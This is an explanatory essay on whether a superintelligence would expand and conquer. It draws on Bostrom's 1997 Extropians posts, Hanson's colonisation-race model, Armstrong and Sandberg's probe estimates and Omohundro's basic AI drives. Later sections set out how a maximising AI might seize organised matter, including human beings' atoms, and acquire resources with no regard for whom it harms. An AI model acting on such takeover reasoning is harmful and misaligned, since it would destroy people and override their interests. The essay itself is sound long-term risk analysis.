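# Would a superintelligence expand and conquer? Competition for space and the maximising of valued structures

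## The question and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. If people ever build one, it might stay where it began, or it might spread through space and take over the matter and energy there, including matter that others already hold. Philosophers of the long-term future ask which to expect. The familiar answer is based on competition, in which agents that take more room outgrow those that take less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different answer, which doesn't require competitors, in an email on 28 August 1997 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who expected technology to remake human life.

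### The exchange of August 1997

Bostrom was replying to a message posted a few hours earlier in a thread called *Goo prophylaxis*. In it, a list member and truck driver who signed as EvMick (1997) asked why a society with working nanotechnology would be interested in "conquest and expansion", since the traditional reasons for both seemed to be disappearing. EvMick often met homeless people on the road and did not mug them, because they had nothing worth taking. EvMick argued that someone with mature nanotechnology, who could get raw material from the ocean or a landfill, would have just as little reason to exploit anyone and would be more likely to give things away.

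Bostrom's reply (1997) began with the usual arguments, including the economist Malthus's claim that population tends to outrun its resources and the Darwinian pressure to fill any open ecological space. Bostrom thought these arguments weaker than many people suppose when applied to a "post-transition world", meaning the world after such technology has arrived. He preferred to picture a superintelligence that tries to maximise what it regards as "physical value-structures" and so wants to "organize as much matter as possible" in the way it thinks most valuable. Strategic or ethical reasons aside, "it makes no difference" to such an agent whether the matter is untouched or some other computer has already organised it less than optimally.

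Bostrom's reply is one paragraph long, and he does not defend its last step. He wrote it during an argument about a different subject, who would control molecular nanotechnology. In *What Is Transhumanism?* he describes this as the hypothetical manufacture of machines to atomic precision. It would include "assemblers", devices that position single atoms and so can build almost any structure that chemistry permits, including copies of themselves. He credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the first detailed analysis of whether such a device is physically possible. Robert Freitas, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, describes the "gray goo problem" as the risk that self-replicating nanorobots, loose in the natural environment, quickly turn that environment into more nanorobots. In his message of 26 August 1997, Bostrom used "grey goo" more broadly, to mean any nanomachines that cause indiscriminate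 destruction.

Bostrom had started the discussion on 18 August with *Hanson antiproliferation method?* (1997), in which he asked the list how to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction, given that even early nanotechnology might be enough to eliminate all intelligent life on Earth. World government was one possible answer. The list then discussed whether the first power to possess the technology would rule everyone else. Bostrom thought it probably would. Mark Grant (1997) answered that people could have said the same of gunpowder and nuclear weapons, and that a balance of power soon forms wherever several groups can develop a new technology. Carl Feynman (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, expected the technology to come in stages, each requiring thousands of "genius-years", so that nobody could get from the first stage to the last alone and in secret.

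On 27 August 1997, Bostrom replied to Feynman that a world of several such powers would not remain stable even if the technology matured slowly. He said that either the rivals would negotiate a merger, or the stronger would obliterate the weaker, rebuild, and "expand spherically at a good fraction of the light speed". EvMick quoted this passage when he asked why anybody would want to conquer.

Grant had meanwhile complained that Bostrom seemed to side with the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every species it meets. Bostrom replied on 27 August 1997 that he had not taken sides. He was discussing what was likely to happen, and he thought it important that people not let their wishes influence their estimates. His reply concerned the rise of a single power, but the message on value-structures, sent the next day, is also a forecast. It describes what an agent with certain aims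 would do and does not recommend building one.

### Expansion, conquest and the agents involved

EvMick asked about conquest and expansion together, but they are different. Expansion means taking control of matter and energy that nobody holds, and conquest means taking control of them from another agent against its will. An agent could do either without the other. It could settle a billion empty galaxies and leave every inhabited one alone, or it could disarm its rivals on Earth and never launch a probe. EvMick's comparison with the homeless works only against conquest, because it relies on a poor neighbour having nothing worth taking, whereas an unclaimed galaxy has a great deal.

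Matter is virgin if no agent has yet arranged it for a purpose, and organised if some agent has already arranged it for its own purposes. Expansion will mostly take virgin matter, and conquest will mostly take organised matter. But conquest could also take virgin matter, such as a star system that a power holds but has left untouched, and expansion could take organised matter that a dead civilisation left behind and nobody now holds.

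A valued structure, which Bostrom calls a "value-structure", is an arrangement of matter that an agent values for its own sake. It might consist of happy minds, or of something no human would care about. In his follow-up of 29 August 1997, Bostrom took the values as given, whether a constructor had designed them in or they had arisen by accident. A maximiser is an agent that always prefers more of what it values. The superintelligence in Bostrom's message is a maximiser because he describes it as one.

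A superintelligence would not necessarily seek to expand just because it fits the definition. In *FAQ: superintelligence*, written for the list's readers in August 1998, Bostrom defined it as "any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom, scientific creativity and social skills among those fields. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious, so a human brain with extra circuitry could qualify. Bostrom also mentioned a weaker sense, a human-like mind running at a much higher speed. Such a mind might well keep a human sense of having enough.

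The definition concerns intellect, not power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of the book. Davis denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asked what would follow if an elephant and a mouse were the better comparison.

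An agent may want to expand without being able to, or be able to without wanting to. Bostrom separated motive from ability in *Goo prophylaxis: consensus* (1997). One of the points of near consensus he put to the list was that a nanotech power without ethical motives would gain more than it lost by eliminating its competitors, "provided it had the ability to do so". A reader can accept or reject this claim whether or not they think any agent could reach another galaxy.

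Another term from the same circle is "singleton", which Bostrom defined in a message of 8 September 1998 as "a power which does not face any external competition", with its behaviour "constrained only by physical nature and by self-imposed standards". In political terms, it is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The term helps to distinguish the arguments for expansion. A singleton has no outside rivals to drive it to expand, so if it expanded anyway, the reason would have to lie in its aims or in what happens inside it. Bostrom noted in the same message that a singleton could choose to contain a "tooth-and-claw ecology", in which case competition would continue within its borders.

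### How much there is to take

The amount of matter within reach is enormous but finite. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, and a traveller who leaves later can reach fewer of them. Let a(t) be the factor by which space has stretched at time t, set to 1 today. In a short time dt, light covers a distance of dt/a(t), measured on today's map of the universe. As a(t) grows, this distance shrinks, and the sum from now to the infinite future converges. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts the total at about 16.6 billion light years. Nothing that leaves from here, now or later, will get beyond that radius, and the philosopher Toby Ord calls the region inside it the affectable universe.

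*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) treats how much of this region a civilisation could settle as an engineering question, and explicitly sets aside the question of motive. In its scenario, a civilisation takes Mercury apart and turns it into a swarm of solar collectors. Each batch of collectors powers the mining of the next, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, dismantling the whole planet takes about 31 years. The swarm then powers launchers that fire probes straight at every reachable galaxy, rather than having them hop from star to star. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and whatever else the project needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator, and repeat the calculations for a very cautious 500-ton design.

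| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Rocket used for braking | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy, 30 g replicator | The same, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | fission | 116 million | about 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | antimatter | 4.13 billion | about 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times are calculated for a swarm assumed to turn a third of the Sun's output into useful energy and use all of it for the launch. Fusion probes need the most energy, although they are not the fastest, because each must carry about 15 tons to slow itself down, compared with 5 kilograms for an antimatter probe. Even in the worst case the launch takes only six hours, which gives the paper its title. A civilisation spread over a few star systems could carry out the project with a tiny fraction of its resources.

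These are estimates of what known physics permits, for machines that nobody has built. Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as their most vulnerable assumptions. At 99% of light speed, a grain of dust can destroy an unshielded probe, and the number of probes needed for one to arrive rises exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. Their figures give 31 probes for the farthest targets, which they round up to 40 per galaxy. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives roughly 700 trillion. They concede that in such a universe it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, though their calculation assumes no shielding.

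How many lives the reachable stars could support depends on how they are used. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, starts with planets. He supposes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable for creatures like us, or could be made so, and that each such planet houses a billion people for a billion years, with each person living a century. That comes to 10¹⁶ lives per inhabited planet. An Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo (2022) reports Bostrom's estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are within reach. The higher number gives about 10³⁵ human lives.

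He then estimates how many human lives could be emulated on computers. Collectors around each star would capture most of its light and power computation for as long as the star shines. Across all reachable stars, this gives at least 10⁸⁵ operations (*Superintelligence 8*). If emulating one human brain for a century takes around 10²⁷ operations, that is enough for at least 10⁵⁸ century-long lives. Bostrom regards this as a lower bound, since a civilisation could do more computation with the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool.

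Human lives are a convenient unit, but a maximiser might count something else and get a different total. The gap between Bostrom's two results matters whatever the unit. The same stars can support some 10²³ times as many lives in computers as on planets. To an agent that wants as many minds as possible, a star that its owners use only to warm one inhabited planet is almost as wasted as a star with no owner. Bostrom also assumes that the observable universe holds no other civilisations, so his estimate covers what an agent could gain by expansion alone. If there are other civilisations, the agent could get part of that total only by conquest or agreement.

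There are four views on what a superintelligence would do with resources on this scale. The competitive view is that wherever many agents can spread, those that seize the most space will eventually outnumber the rest, whatever most of them wanted at the start. Bostrom's own view is that a maximiser would spread even without rivals, and would have no basic reason to spare matter that others have organised. EvMick's view is that abundance removes the motive to expand or conquer, because an agent that can make everything it wants from the matter it already has needs neither more space nor its neighbours' goods. Feynman, in a passage that Bostrom quoted on 31 August 1997, held that trade may be more beneficial than conquest, even between parties of vastly unequal power.

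## The case from competition for space

Bostrom's reply to EvMick mentioned Malthus and Darwin together, and people often treat their arguments as one. The Malthusian argument is that a population that keeps growing will eventually need more matter than it has, so it must spread or go short. The Darwinian argument is about which agents make up the population. If some agents spread and others stay at home, those in distant places will descend from the ones that spread, even if most agents never wanted to spread. Either process can happen without the other. Identical colonists who all reproduce at the same rate would run short of room with no selection among them, and a population of constant size could still come to consist of the descendants of its most mobile members.

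### Growth against a sphere

According to Bostrom (2009), Malthus held that the lower classes could never permanently escape poverty, because any improvement in their condition meant more surviving children. Expanding to other stars could offer a way out by giving a civilisation new territory every year, but the yearly gain would shrink relative to the territory it already had.

Nothing travels faster than light, so t years after the first departure settlers can occupy at most a sphere of radius ct. Its volume is (4/3)πc³t³ and grows by 4πc³t² a year, which is a proportional growth rate of 3/t. After 100 years the territory can grow by at most 3% a year, after 300 years by 1%, and after 3,000 years by 0.1%. This rate doesn't depend on the speed of travel. Settlers who move at a tenth of light speed get a thousandth of the volume, but it grows by the same percentage each year.

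A population that grows at a constant rate r therefore grows proportionally faster than its territory once t exceeds 3/r. At 1% a year this happens after 300 years. Space per person peaks then and falls to about 3% of the peak by year 1,000 and roughly one part in 80,000 by year 2,000. Slower growth only delays the peak, which comes after about 4,300 years for a population that doubles once in a thousand years. Growth also quickly uses up the total space within reach. At 1% a year, a population multiplies by 10²⁰ in about 4,600 years, less time than light takes to cross a twentieth of the Milky Way. That is enough people to give every star in Bostrom's higher estimate of the number within reach a population the size of Earth's.

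The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on growth continuing. Bostrom recalls that Paul Ehrlich's *Population Bomb* (1968) and the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. This did not happen, partly because farmers grew more food and people had fewer children. A superintelligence might have even less reason to multiply, since it could add computing power to one mind instead of making more minds. But minds that run as software could copy themselves as fast as they can build hardware, so their numbers could grow by far more than 1% a year.

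Scarcity can arise even if most lineages stop growing. If one lineage in a million keeps growing at 1% a year while the rest hold steady, it equals all the others combined after about 1,400 years. Restraint therefore prevents scarcity only if it extends to nearly all agents. Whether it will is a question about selection, so the Malthusian argument relies partly on the Darwinian one.

Expansion eases scarcity for the whole population as long as unclaimed matter remains. Conquest only moves matter from one holder to another, so it can help the winner but cannot raise the average.

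### Hanson's race between the stars

The economist Hanson (1998) turned the Darwinian argument into a mathematical model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He took the idea from a remark by Carl Feynman, a participant in the 1997 thread, and thanked Bostrom among others for comments.

Several astronomers had argued the opposite. Hanson quotes Michael Papagiannis, who wrote in 1984 that the distances between stars limit growth, and that only civilisations which replace material goals with non-material ones survive this limit. He also quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they get far. Both arguments are about selection too, but they concern which civilisations survive at home. Sagan and Newman recognised that, for their argument to work, peaceful habits would have to hold, with very high precision, in every state and every individual.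 One exception with the means to launch is enough to start the process Hanson describes.

In his model, space is nearly empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Whoever lands first gets the oasis. The average number of seeds that survive to reach new oases, for each seed that has landed, is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A)

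- x is the distance a seed flies, and v is its speed, so x/v is the flight time.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, including both the stay at the oasis and the flight.
- T − x/v is therefore the time the colony spends growing before it launches.
- R is what the colony can spend on seeds after that much growth, once it has paid for the launcher.
- C is the cost of one seed, which depends on how fast and how tough it is.
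- A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the trip on average. It rises with distance.

R divided by C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing that number by A gives the number that survive. Empty oases are plentiful at the very front of the wave, so each survivor founds a colony.

If the colonies at the front have G = 2, their numbers double with each generation. One of them could launch earlier, with half as many seeds, and still replace itself. Its descendants would gain a little time at every step and pull ahead. The same reasoning applies whenever G is above 1, while below 1 a lineage dies out. In the long run, the colonies at the front will therefore be those whose strategy gives the highest average speed, x/T, while keeping G at 1 or more, and that strategy has G = 1. The number of seeds launched from each oasis then equals A, and on average only one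 survives, even if the colony launches a thousand.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds are lost every five light-years. A colony has the resources to launch its first seed after 10 years, and the number it could launch then doubles every five years until year 40 and every 20 years after that. Each row below uses the distance at which exactly one seed survives.

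| Stay at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance flown | Landing to landing | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4 | 10 light-years | 40 years | 0.25 |
| 30 years | 16 | 20 light-years | 70 years | 0.286 |
| 40 years | 64 | 30 light-years | 100 years | 0.30 |
| 60 years | 128 | 35 light-years | 130 years | 0.269 |
| 80 years | 256 | 40 light-years | 160 years | 0.25 |

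The colonies that stay 40 years win. If they aimed at oases 25 light-years away instead, two seeds would survive and the lineage would double each generation, but it would fall behind because it would advance at only 0.278 of light speed.

In the example, the best time to launch is just as growth slows. Hanson proves that this is true whenever the risk per light-year is constant. He infers that colonists with such preferences would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had begun to slow. He also finds that tougher seeds are worth far more. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, a seed that penetrates twice as well has a one in a million chance of surviving, so a colony should be willing to spend up to a million times as much on it.

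Only the colonists whose habits happen to carry them outward fastest will have descendants at the front of the expansion. No colonist has to want to be there for its own sake, and they may care about art or their grandchildren.

### Life at the front and behind it

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a book chapter written ten years later about the world in a million years, Hanson describes how such colonists might live. He pictures seeds ranging in size from a pollen grain to a battleship. Frontier colonists spend little on luxuries and grow as fast as they can, with no regard for the state in which they leave the oasis. Their lives are as hard as those of most wild animals. Hanson neither recommends this future nor warns against it, and he says such colonists could still find value and happiness in their lives.

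Most colonists eventually fall behind the front, if only through bad luck. They find the best oases taken, so they stay longer, send more and slower seeds, and take wild gambles to catch up. If all colonists cared only about the race, they would use up the easy fuel in the regions behind the front and leave much of the rest untouched.

But Hanson thinks some colonists would probably stay put. A lineage loses little in the race by leaving a few settlers behind, and a few are enough to repopulate a region. He assumes that holding a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than seizing one, so the first to stay would keep it. The race would do little to shape their habits, which Hanson calls "somewhat arbitrary". On his account, competition decides who reaches a place first but leaves its later use open. His account also gives more reason to expect expansion than conquest, since the winners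 at the front are taking oases that nobody holds.

Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his package of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Multiplied together, those minimums guarantee an expected share of only 0.25%. He offers the model as a clear baseline for comparing other scenarios, and people who cite it as a forecast often leave that out.

### What selection needs

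Hanson explicitly assumes that colonists differ in their aims, that their descendants keep those aims, and that colonies are free to act on them. He also assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it, and that the race runs for many generations. Each of these assumptions could fail for a superintelligence, some more easily than others.

Variation among rival founders is easy to imagine, since ten powers with different aims might launch at once. Hanson notes that one or two founders determined to win the race would be enough, given sufficient generations. Variation among the descendants of a single superintelligence is much harder to get. Animals vary because reproduction introduces errors, but a digital mind can check its copies against each other. If a probe carries seven copies of its instructions and takes a majority vote on each bit, it gets a bit wrong only when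 at least four copies have an error there. If copying flips one bit in a million and the errors are independent, an exabyte of instructions has about one chance in 3,600 of containing a single wrong bit.

The same technique makes inheritance nearly perfect, which is a problem for the argument because selection requires children who resemble their parents closely but not exactly. If copying is exact, selection can favour some of the founders' types over others, but it cannot produce new ones. Even without copying errors, though, a mind that learns for a million years or designs a cleverer successor might come to want something else. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could prevent this.

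The colonists' autonomy looks more secure. While the home system is still growing quickly, its later, richer expeditions can overtake anyone who leaves against its wishes. Once that growth slows, Hanson argues, colonists who move fast enough cannot be punished, because no signal or weapon travels faster than light. A central power would have to prevent the race before it began, for instance by fixing every colonist's aims.

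The same light-speed limit makes it hard to police claims on untouched matter, which is why Hanson assumes that whoever arrives first takes everything. But rivals could avoid the need for policing by dividing the sky before launch and building probes that keep to the division. This might prevent the competition, but it isn't guaranteed to, because each rival would have to verify the other's probes and could gain a lot by cheating undetected.

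The argument's weakest point is probably its need for many generations. Sandberg (2018) observes in *Space races* that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, so selection has many generations to work. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches would leave about two generations, one to reach the galaxies and one to reach the stars inside them. Hops of 30 light-years, as in the example above, would take some 3,300 generations to cross the Milky Way. If one type of colonist gains 1% on another in each generation, its relative numbers grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁴ over 3,300 generations, but by only 2% over two generations.

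Hanson's 2008 chapter excludes such launches by assuming that no seed can travel a million light-years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. The disagreement therefore depends on physics, especially on whether intergalactic dust is as sparse as Armstrong and Sandberg suppose. If it is much denser and shields cannot withstand it, colonists would have to make shorter hops, and selection would have more time to act.

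A probe can travel farther by stopping along the way to relaunch, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched once at half the speed of light gets no farther than about 4 billion light-years. Sandberg reports that one that stops every billion years to relaunch gets 86% farther. Stops that far apart still allow few generations of probes. A probe that gathered matter and built copies of itself in flight would allow many more, and the copies could arrive as a swarm across a whole galaxy at once. But gathering matter in flight would take a lot of energy, since bringing a kilogram up to 99% of light speed takes about six times the energy contained in its mass.

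These results give some support to Bostrom's doubt about Darwinian arguments in a "post-transition world", though his message gave no reasons for it. Mature technology would let agents copy their aims almost perfectly and launch across enormous distances, and both abilities would remove conditions that selection requires. Competition could still be a motive, since a superintelligence that expects rivals may launch early to reach distant matter before they do. But it would then be expanding because it cares what happens to that matter, and selection need not have produced that concern.

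### The weight of other aims

Even where selection has time to work, it may not favour agents that want only to spread. In a thought experiment from 2012, two neighbouring civilisations start expanding at about the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to extend their territory as fast as possible. If the Locusts are much faster, they will take almost everything.

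The difference in speed depends on how much extra the Eudaimonians must carry. Any probe needs an artificial intelligence to run it, star charts and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data in all. An instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might add a billionth to that. Data storage is a small part of the probe's mass, next to fuel, shielding and machinery, so the extra data might slow the journey by one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts. At close to light speed, they would arrive less than four days late, a smaller delay than a stray meteorite or an awkward gap between stars would cause.

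The reachable universe is only billions of light-years across, so the race ends long before a handicap of one part in a trillion could decide it. In an endless universe, the rivals would eventually lose, because after a trillion trillion light-years the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead and could surround them.

The Eudaimonians must also be willing to behave like Locusts for a while, putting as much into speed as their rivals do and delaying the happy lives until the remaining matter can no longer help them reach anywhere new. As empty oases run out, burning resources for speed gains them less, and they can stop. If the Locusts have no other use for matter, they might burn even the last of it in hopeless attempts to catch up. On these assumptions, the Eudaimonians could end up with about half the universe and fill it with what they value.

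This requires patience and stable aims over billions of years. The Eudaimonians must also be able to hold what they have taken, or they will have to keep using resources for defence instead of for happy lives. They must also spread, because a civilisation that cares only for its home planet loses the competition for space outright, however well it copies. Competition therefore selects much more strongly for expansion than between different kinds of expander. It could explain why agents fill the universe, but it gives little indication of what they would fill it with.

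### What a race would burn

The comparison assumes that much matter is left when the race ends. Hanson expects large regions behind the front to hold "vast unused resources", although the title of his 1998 paper suggests otherwise. The paper does not calculate what fraction of the matter its colonists would burn.

Energy sets one limit on the waste. Suppose a civilisation has a mass R of resources, turns a fraction f of it into probes, and converts the rest into energy to launch them. A probe of mass m at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the probes' total kinetic energy equal to the energy available gives (γ − 1)fRc² = (1 − f)Rc², so γ = 1/f and the speed is c√(1 − f²). A civilisation that puts half its mass into probes can launch them at 87% of light speed. One that puts in only a tenth can launch them at 99.5%, which is about 15% faster, but it has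 only a fifth as many probes.

Sandberg concludes that even very fast expansion uses a tiny share of the resources it gains. With perfect conversion of mass to energy, one solar system's worth of matter could send about 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster, at 96% of light speed. He still thinks settlement could do harm, because rival groups that lose contact without good ground rules could waste a great deal, and resources may be worth up to 10³⁰ times more to a civilisation that waits for a much colder universe.

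His races also differ from Hanson's. When two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins everything. It copies each of the poorer group's launches and uses its surplus to make its own probes faster. The poorer group's best hope is surprise. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years, but can get there in 214 if it first spends a few years seizing nearby matter and then launches with everything it has gathered. The richer group loses by mistake, since it could have done the same. A race for distant matter therefore gives both sides a reason to seize nearby matter first.

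Small differences in speed can decide who arrives first. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about three and a half times the energy, and over a billion light-years the probe arrives about nine million years earlier. In a 2026 online discussion of what this means for equal rivals, some participants argued that the rising energy needed for more speed makes it pointless to burn much, while others thought that each side would keep committing resources to stay ahead, by building more ships if not faster ones.

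A simple game from that discussion shows how bad the second case could be. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Player A spends c_A of its half on the race, player B spends c_B, and each gets a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. A's payoff is (0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B), so A gains from spending more until c_B/(c_A + c_B)² falls to 1. If both reason the same way, each spends 0.25, half of what it had, and finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. A peaceful split would have left each with the equivalent of a whole galaxy.

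The game assumes that if one player doubles its spending and the other doesn't, its odds of winning double. Raising each player's spending to a power k before calculating the odds relaxes this assumption, and each player then spends k/4 of a galaxy in equilibrium. With k = 1, the players burn half their holdings, as before. With k = 0.04, extra spending barely improves the odds, and each player burns a hundredth of a galaxy, or 2% of what it had.

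The value of k also affects how well an agent can compete by imitation. *The strategy-stealing assumption* considers a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an artificial intelligence with other aims controls 1%. Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans should expect to keep 99% of the influence, because they could divide into 99 groups that each do as well as the AI. This requires the humans to have an equivalent of every strategy open to the AI. Burning may break that equivalence. In the game, a Locust player values its half of the first galaxy only as fuel, so it burns all of it. With k = 1, a player who values its half for other reasons does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, and it gets only 29% of the second galaxy. With k = 0.04, it burns about 0.01 and gets 46%.

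Physics does not clearly settle which value is closer. The steep rise in energy needed for extra speed suggests a low k, as does the time it takes to use a star's energy. Using all the light of a Sun-like star for 100,000 years, long enough for light to cross the Milky Way, takes about one part in 100,000 of what the star gives off over ten billion years. To use more in that time, a colony would have to convert the star's mass directly and quickly. But Sandberg notes that once both sides' probes have reached the highest safe speed, each further probe works like a lottery ticket, with odds that depend on the two sides' resources. That would push k back towards 1, and it is one of two cases in which he thinks it is rational to use resources without limit. One participant in the 2026 discussion had once thought that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources. After looking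 into the physics, they put the chance at about 30% and thought that nobody yet had a strong argument either way.

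## The case from maximising valued structures

Competition might spread agents across the universe, but it would not settle what they do with the matter they reach. Bostrom's argument of 1997 begins with that use. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The agent values some arrangement of matter for its own sake.
2. It always prefers more of this arrangement to less.
3. Most of the matter within reach has some other arrangement.
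4. The agent is able to rearrange it.

If all four hold, the agent will rearrange any piece of matter from which it gains more than it spends.

This argument doesn't require a rival, a growing population or selection over generations, so an agent alone in the universe would expand too. Near-perfect copying, which weakens the Darwinian argument, supports this one, because the agent can rely on a probe a billion light-years away to keep building what the agent values.

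The premise that the agent would prefer most matter arranged differently is easy to accept. Ordinary matter is mostly hydrogen and helium, in stars or thin gas, and few aims would happen to be best served by leaving it there. An agent that valued untouched nature would be an exception. It would gain nothing by rearranging an empty galaxy, though it might want to undo what others had built in an inhabited one. Whether the agent can do the rearranging depends on engineering of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe. The first two premises concern what the agent wants, and the argument would not apply to a superintelligence that was not a maximiser.

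### The gain from a piece of matter

For each piece of matter, the agent can compare what it has with what it could make:

gain = best value − present value − cost of taking and converting

The best value is what the piece would be worth to the agent in the arrangement the agent likes most, and the present value is what it is worth to the agent now. The cost is the valued structure the agent gives up elsewhere by using fuel, machinery and time on this piece. In the invented numbers below, every piece has a best value of 100, and its cost is 1 for conversion plus whatever fighting or travel adds.

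| Piece of matter | Present value to the agent | Total cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin, nearby | 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Organised, weakly defended (conflict costs 5) | 10 | 6 | 84 |
| Virgin, far away (travel costs 20) | 0 | 21 | 79 |
| Organised into something the agent counts as bad (conflict costs 5) | −30 | 6 | 124 |
| Organised, strongly defended (conflict costs 90) | 10 | 91 | −1 |

The sum does not include how much the holder values what it holds. A city might be worth 10 to the agent and a million to its inhabitants, and the agent would still gain 84 by taking it. What the inhabitants want matters only if they can resist, if they can offer a better deal than war, or if the agent's values include their welfare.

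The first two rows of the table differ by 15, although Bostrom saw "no difference" between virgin and organised matter. He had set strategic reasons aside, which explains the 5 lost to conflict. The other 10 remains because an arrangement can be worse than the best one and still be worth something to the agent. The agent is therefore strictly indifferent only if the present arrangement is worth nothing to it.

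His conclusion still holds. A gain of 84 is smaller than a gain of 99, but an agent that can take both pieces will take both, starting with the virgin one. The matter within reach is finite, so once the agent has used the virgin part, it can gain more only by taking the organised part. If virgin matter were endless and the agent could convert only a limited amount at a time, it might always have something better to do than attack a neighbour.

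Distance alone can also reverse the order, as in the table, where the weakly defended neighbour offers more than the far-off virgin matter. The order can also reverse if the superintelligence dislikes what the holder has made. One that wants to minimise suffering, for example, would gain more by taking over a world full of suffering than by taking bare rock. Organised matter may also be easier to convert if the agent can reuse the holder's machines.

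Delay also affects which target the agent should take first. It does best to start with the one that would lose more value by waiting, which may well be the less valuable target. Suppose the neighbour is arming, so that losses from conflict will rise from 5 to 60 if the agent takes the virgin matter first, while the virgin matter will lose only 2 in value if the agent attacks first. Attacking first then yields 84 + 97 = 181, compared with 99 + 29 = 128 for taking the virgin matter first.

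War also uses some resources no matter how small the target is. If defeating a power takes 5,000 units of resources and that power holds 1,000 pieces, the war takes 5 units per piece. If the power holds only 50 pieces, the same war takes 100 units per piece, and the agent should leave it alone. A small holder with good defences could therefore survive next to a maximiser as long as those defences still take a lot of resources to break.

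A maximiser always prefers more, but it may prefer more only slightly. This makes no difference if the outcome is certain, because an agent that uses 5 tonnes of matter to obtain 100 ends up with more either way, but it makes a large difference if the agent could lose. Suppose an agent holds 100 pieces and can launch an attack with a 60% chance of doubling its holdings and a 40% chance of losing everything. If each piece is worth the same to it, attacking has an expected value of 120, compared with 100 for peace, so it attacks. If its value grows with the square root of its holdings, attacking is worth about 8.5 and peace is worth 10, so it doesn't attack. Both agents are maximisers, and both would settle an empty galaxy, where they would lose only one probe if they failed.

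### Values taken as given

Eric Watt Forste, another member of the Extropians list, immediately objected that the formula takes the agent's values for granted. Bostrom seemed to presume a procedure for deciding which arrangement of matter is optimal, and Forste had never come across one. Bostrom replied that he took the values as given and did not assume that anyone could deduce them from self-evident axioms. Translating them into an exact physical state might be easy or hard. He argued that, whatever the values are, a superintelligence that holds them is more likely to realise them than one that does not. In his account, the superintelligence sees this and "decides to junk the other computers in the universe, if it can". He made an exception for values that involve respect for independent individuals.

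This reply fills a gap in the previous day's message. A maximiser could in principle leave matter with its present holders and hope that they come round to building the right thing. Bostrom answers that they probably won't, because they have different aims, and the argument predicts conquest in that case. But a maximiser would gain almost nothing by seizing matter from computers that hold the same values and are about as competent, such as copies of itself, because that matter is already near its best value.

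In March 1999 Bostrom applied the point to human beings. Billy Brown, also on the list, expected a self-improving machine to move beyond nanotechnology to something more exotic so quickly that it would never bother about "its supply of atoms". Bostrom asked "Why not?" and argued that if such a machine were better off "(however slightly)" with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead, unless its makers had taken care to make it ethical.

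"However slightly" is the right threshold, since the formula depends only on whether the gain is above zero. The Earth has about three millionths of the mass of the Sun, and Bostrom's higher estimate puts 10²⁰ stars within reach, so a superintelligence that left people both the Earth and the Sun would give up something like one part in 10²⁰ of what it could have. That gain is enough if taking them involves no loss and the superintelligence has no preference for leaving them, but a very small loss or preference would outweigh it.

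### From valued structures to useful resources

In 2003 Bostrom used the same picture for an ethical argument. In *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for at least a hundred trillion human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over ten million years if it reduces the risk of never getting there by one percentage point. The same reasoning applies to a maximiser of anything else, so an agent that has not begun to expand may be making sure that it will succeed.

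The argument still covered only agents that value some arrangement of matter. In *The Basic AI Drives*, presented in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) extended it to nearly any goal. He used "drives" for tendencies, such as acquiring resources, that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. The transcript of the conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Having more of these helps with almost every goal, and a system has no built-in concern for whom it hurts in getting them.

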